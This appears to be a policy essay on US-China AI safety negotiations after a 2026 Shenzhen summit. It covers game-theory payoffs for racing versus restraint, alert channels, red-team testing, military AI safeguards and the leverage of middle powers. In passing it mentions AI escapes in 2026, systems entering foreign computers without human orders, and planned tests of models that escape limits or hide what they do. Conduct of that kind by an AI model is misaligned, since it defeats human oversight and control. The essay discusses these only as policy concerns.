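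The White House had promised another exchange under the dialogue by November, and Yonhap took this to mean the Shenzhen summit. If so, the exchange was part of an hour-long meeting that also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran.

The two governments have become more specific since 2024, moving from a principle to a dialogue, then to a channel and a list of topics, but they still have much left to specify. When Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, they specified the cable route and the type of teleprinter. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, officials had not said publicly who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

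American politics could also interrupt the talks. Trump's party lost control of Congress in November, and the Senate's leading Democrat, Charles Schumer, called a three-way summit with Xi and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen "a historic embarrassment". A treaty would need the votes of many senators who agree with him. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who see the new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal as further threats to the détente. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, less than a month after Britain takes over the G20 presidency.

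### When racing pays

Whether Washington and Beijing would agree to real limits depends on what each expects to gain by racing. Suppose each can either hold back its most advanced AI work or race ahead with it, and neither worries about losing control. The scores below are invented, and the American score comes first in each pair.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
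| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Trust does not solve this, because each country would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own. An agreement would need penalties for cheating and a good chance of detecting it.

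Now suppose both governments believe that racing could lead to a loss of control, in which each country would lose 20 points, whoever built the system. They put the chance at 10% if one country races and 13% if both do, because developers in a close race test less. Each country's expected loss is 2 points if one races and 2.6 if both do.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
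| **United States races** | 2, −2 | −1.6, −1.6 |

A country that races alone now gets 2, less than the 3 it would get if both held back. But if its rival is racing, it gets −1.6 by racing too and −2 by holding back. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each country prefers to hold back if it is sure the other will, and races if it is not.

Racing alone is worth one point more than joint restraint before anyone counts the danger. With a probability *q* that a lone racer causes a loss of control, the temptation lasts only while

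4 − 20*q* > 3,

so it disappears once *q* exceeds 5%. How much trust a country needs then depends on how worried it is. At the 10% and 13% in the example, it should hold back if it is at least 29% sure that its rival will. If it thinks the chances are only 6% and 8%, it needs to be 75% sure. Inspections are therefore most useful to a government that is only just worried enough to want a deal.

Washington and Beijing would sign only if both were worried about the danger from AI. If Beijing took the danger seriously and Washington thought it negligible, Washington would race and Beijing would do best to race too. This also makes it hard to tell which game the two countries are playing, since a frightened government that distrusts its rival behaves much like one that sees little danger.

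American policy in 2025 fitted the prisoner's dilemma, because Kratsios dismissed existential risk. After the escapes of 2026, the president signed an accord that asks companies to stop their models from hacking by accident. He probably sees more danger than he did before, but there is little sign that he sees enough danger to prefer joint restraint to American leadership. Xi talks about loss of control more readily, but China's laboratories are racing too.

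The model is crude, since companies make many of these decisions and governments can hold back to varying degrees. It still suggests that good evidence about loss of control could do more to bring about an agreement than diplomatic pressure. An American president who learned that the danger was 10% instead of 1% would have a selfish reason to want China's cooperation.

### How the lead looks from each capital

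The tables assume two equal countries, but the United States has five times China's computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel. Even so, Chris McGuire estimates that the American lead in models is only about eight months. The hardware gap should widen unless Chinese companies can get more foreign chips, because China makes so few of its own.

American officials can take those figures to mean that their advantage is valuable but easy to lose. The Straits Times reported that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Singer expected Chinese models to match Mythos's hacking abilities soon.

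Chinese commentators are also encouraged by the narrow gap between the two countries in AI. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that they and the state media thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They expected more chip controls but did not think these would stop Chinese firms. If Beijing expects to catch up, it has little reason to accept a freeze now.

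An unequal freeze also gives the country left behind less reason to comply. Suppose joint restraint that left China behind was worth only 2 points to Beijing instead of 3. Racing alone would then be worth two points more than complying, and Beijing would have to estimate the danger at more than 10%, rather than 5%, before it preferred to comply. A limit that allowed China to catch up would create the same problem in Washington.

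### Deals that need little trust

The temptation to cheat is much smaller for narrower measures. A country that secures its models against theft benefits even if its rival does nothing. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this approach "parallel" action, in which each government does what it thinks wise and tells the other about it.

Experts disagree about how much further the two governments could go. McGuire wants the talks to lead eventually to constraints on AI development, heavier for China than for the United States. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hopes for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and stolen models. MacCarthy and Schonander think both ask too much at this stage. They want specialists from the two governments to meet regularly and compare methods without bargaining, and would leave red lines until the two sides have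 built some trust.

So far the governments have stayed closest to MacCarthy and Schonander's modest version. Their advice is a sensible start, but it isn't enough. Parallel action works when each country wants to act regardless of what the other does, but it cannot help with a danger that each would reduce only if the other did the same. Such dangers are the main reason to want an international agreement.

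#### Keeping models from non-state actors

Neither government wants a terrorist group to have a model that can design a pathogen or disable a bank. Under Bessent's protocol, officials could compare ways of checking customers, protecting a model's parameters from theft and spotting misuse.

Open-weight models are an obvious problem for the protocol. Almost all of China's models are open, so anyone can download them, including the groups the protocol is supposed to stop. MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to use the talks to press China to close its models, because Beijing would take that as an attempt to hold back its industry. Washington also encourages American companies to publish open models. At most, the two governments could probably agree to test such models for dangerous abilities before publication and remove or weaken any they find.

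Suspicion of theft also makes an agreement harder to reach. In June the US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* connected the government's pressure on the company with a hacking incident linked to China. American officials will hesitate to tell Beijing how they protect models that they think it may be trying to steal.

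#### Testing and alerts

Before the Beijing summit, Singer proposed that the two sides start with testing. They could discuss how to organise red teams, groups of experts who try to make a model misbehave so that developers can fix the weakness. Under his proposal, they would not share the prompts that make models disclose sensitive data, or the specialist biological knowledge used in tests. Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's. The two countries therefore have results to compare, which they largely lacked in 2024. Bessent's November list included testing before release, so the idea has moved from a think tank to official policy.

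The alert channel needs a definition of an incident. A practical one might cover any AI system that enters computers in the other country without a human order, and any theft of a model with serious hacking or biological abilities. Officials could then send a warning without admitting how the system worked. Triolo expected the September talks to try to settle more basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Without agreed definitions, each government will decide for itself which incidents to report, and will probably report few.

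#### Safeguards for military AI

In September, American and Chinese security experts put forward more ambitious ideas from "track-two" talks, which are unofficial meetings meant to inform governments. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) describes the proposals of one participant, Jiang of Fudan University, in most detail.

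Jiang wants to forbid AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or from attacking nuclear command systems without a human order. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He proposes a hotline between the two militaries for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". He worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone knew what had happened.

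The rule on nuclear launches would require no new concession from either country, because both accepted the principle in 2024. The rule on command systems would do more, because an intrusion into those systems could make a government fear that it was about to lose the ability to retaliate. But the ban would cover only attacks that AI makes by itself, so a general could still order an attack, and the victim could not easily tell whether a human had approved it.

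Protection for civilian infrastructure would be hardest to agree on, because a country that regards access to a rival's infrastructure networks as a military asset will not give it up for a promise about AI. In February 2024 American agencies warned that hackers backed by the Chinese state had entered the networks of American energy, water and transport operators, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a crisis. China denied it.

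The shared definition may be the most useful part. Trump and Xi agreed two months later that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, but that could mean an officer who studies each target or one who approves a list of a hundred. If the experts could settle how much time and information that officer needs, the leaders' understanding would start to have a definite meaning. Perry World House thinks agreements covering both AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than other agreements on either subject. One reason is that commercial developers have already published some of their testing standards, so negotiators could refer to those without exposing secret programmes.

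Washington and Beijing may take a while to reach an agreement even if both want one. China handles military AI within its arms control bureaucracy, while the United States divides the work among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

### Where Russia fits

Russia matters little to an agreement on frontier AI, though it matters a great deal to one on weapons. It has no laboratories that compete with the American and Chinese leaders, and all countries other than the United States and China together hold only a tenth of the largest supercomputers' computing power. A limit on training runs could start without Russia, though inspectors would have to watch for chips being moved there.

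An agreement on AI in nuclear command would be badly incomplete without Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin took a small step by declaring that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China still refuses three-way talks on reducing arsenals because its own is much smaller. A promise to keep people in control of nuclear weapons would avoid that dispute, since it does not depend on how many warheads a country has.

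Russia is also a G20 member and could block consensus on Andy Burnham's compact. It might do so simply to bargain over sanctions or Ukraine. Britain has supported Ukraine throughout the war and has little to offer Moscow, so it would need China to persuade Putin not to block the text.

### What middle powers can offer

Burnham hopes to do for AI what Gordon Brown did for banking in 2009, according to ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report. Britain will first have to win agreement on technical standards, on a tight timetable. Britain and other middle powers can try to influence Washington and Beijing in several ways, but most of these work better as offers of help than as pressure.

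#### The chair

As G20 president, Britain can raise AI with Trump and Xi even if neither asks for it. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the two leaders expected to meet again at the Miami summit in December. Burnham could ask them there to let other countries join parts of what they have already agreed. For example, the G20 might adopt their definition of an incident, and members could alert one another as well as the two powers.

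That would suit Trump better than a British text, because American officials would have written much of it. Kratsios might still see it as a step towards global governance. Britain could answer that each government would run its own end of the channel.

#### Tests that both sides might believe

AISI's early access to American models is valuable but fragile. After the June order, the US government continued to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved American users. Britain could lose access to the next model if it used AISI's findings to embarrass Washington.

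AISI can test China's open-weight models without anyone's permission. It could run the same tests on American and Chinese models and publish how often each tried to escape its limits or hid what it was doing. The results would bear directly on the beliefs that determine whether Washington and Beijing face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

Beijing may not trust a British government body that works with the intelligence services. Britain could share the work with Singapore, which has its own AI safety institute and good relations with both Washington and Beijing. Britain could also propose inviting China into the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which launched without China in November 2024. Chinese testers who found the same dangers themselves would convince Beijing more than any British report would.

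#### Markets and chips

The EU can keep a model off a market of about 450 million people if its developer breaks European rules. This gives it influence over companies, but they can also choose to withhold products. In 2024 Apple and Meta held back AI products from the EU and blamed its regulations. Threatening the leading American developers might also provoke tariffs. Market access is therefore most useful for enforcing duties that developers can meet cheaply, such as reporting incidents, and gives the EU little influence over a government that has decided to race to develop AI.

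The chip supply chain seems to offer stronger leverage. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, home to TSMC, ASML and two of the three main makers of fast memory, could in principle slow both powers by withholding supplies. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and ASML's machines contain American technology. So far Washington has used this leverage more than those three countries have, by pressing the Dutch government into restricting ASML's sales to China.

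These countries would do better to offer information. TSMC, ASML and the memory makers have records of how many chips and machines they have sold and to whom. If their governments agreed to share those records with inspectors, a limit on large training runs would be much easier to check. Neither Washington nor Beijing could easily build such a record alone.

#### Starting without one of the two

If one power refused, Britain could still begin with the other. By the UN panel's figures, an agreement among all countries except China would cover up to 85% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and one among all countries except the United States would cover up to 25%. A coalition with China but not the United States would also leave out most of the leading laboratories, so a coalition with the United States would control far more of the danger.

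There is a precedent for adding China later. In 1987 the G7 countries agreed on rules for exporting missile technology. China was not involved, but in 1992 it promised to observe the rules in return for relief from American sanctions. It has never joined the group, and American officials have often accused Chinese firms of ignoring the rules. Still, the G7's agreement gave Washington a standard to ask Beijing to meet.

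An AI coalition without China would have to avoid looking like another export control. It could publish its safety standards, let Chinese laboratories adopt them without joining, and promise not to use members' incident reports for trade restrictions. Burnham may find a coalition without the United States more tempting if Trump refuses to sign, since China and the EU have signed summit texts that Washington rejected. Such an agreement could still help with standards and alerts, but it would do almost nothing about an American laboratory close to recursive self-improvement.

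#### Do they have too little to offer?

Sceptics can point out that Washington and Beijing reached all their understandings on AI in bilateral talks. After the Shenzhen summit, Jonathan Eyal of RUSI told Reuters, "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." Britain cannot offer Trump a better trade deal than China can, or offer Xi the chips he wants. On this view, Burnham's presidency will produce a communiqué while the real negotiation happens elsewhere.

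The sceptics are right that no middle power can force Washington or Beijing to accept a limit it does not want. Britain helped bring about the nuclear test ban of 1963, when Harold Macmillan pressed John F. Kennedy to keep negotiating and British officials joined the final talks in Moscow. But Britain had its own bombs to test then, whereas its best-known AI laboratory now belongs to Google.

Sweden, which had no nuclear weapons, is a better model. In 1976 an international disarmament conference accepted its proposal for a group of scientists to study how countries could work together to detect underground nuclear tests. Seismologists from rival blocs spent the next two decades working out how to share and analyse their measurements. When governments agreed to ban all nuclear tests in 1996, much of the monitoring system was ready to build. The system has since detected every test North Korea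 announced.

The United States and China have still not ratified that ban, so Swedish science was not enough to make them accept it. But because of that work, no government could use the lack of a monitoring system as an excuse once most governments wanted a treaty. Britain could do the same for AI by paying for shared tests and verification equipment now, and by keeping American and Chinese engineers working on them when their leaders fall out. The Swedish effort took twenty years, though, and AI development may leave much less time.
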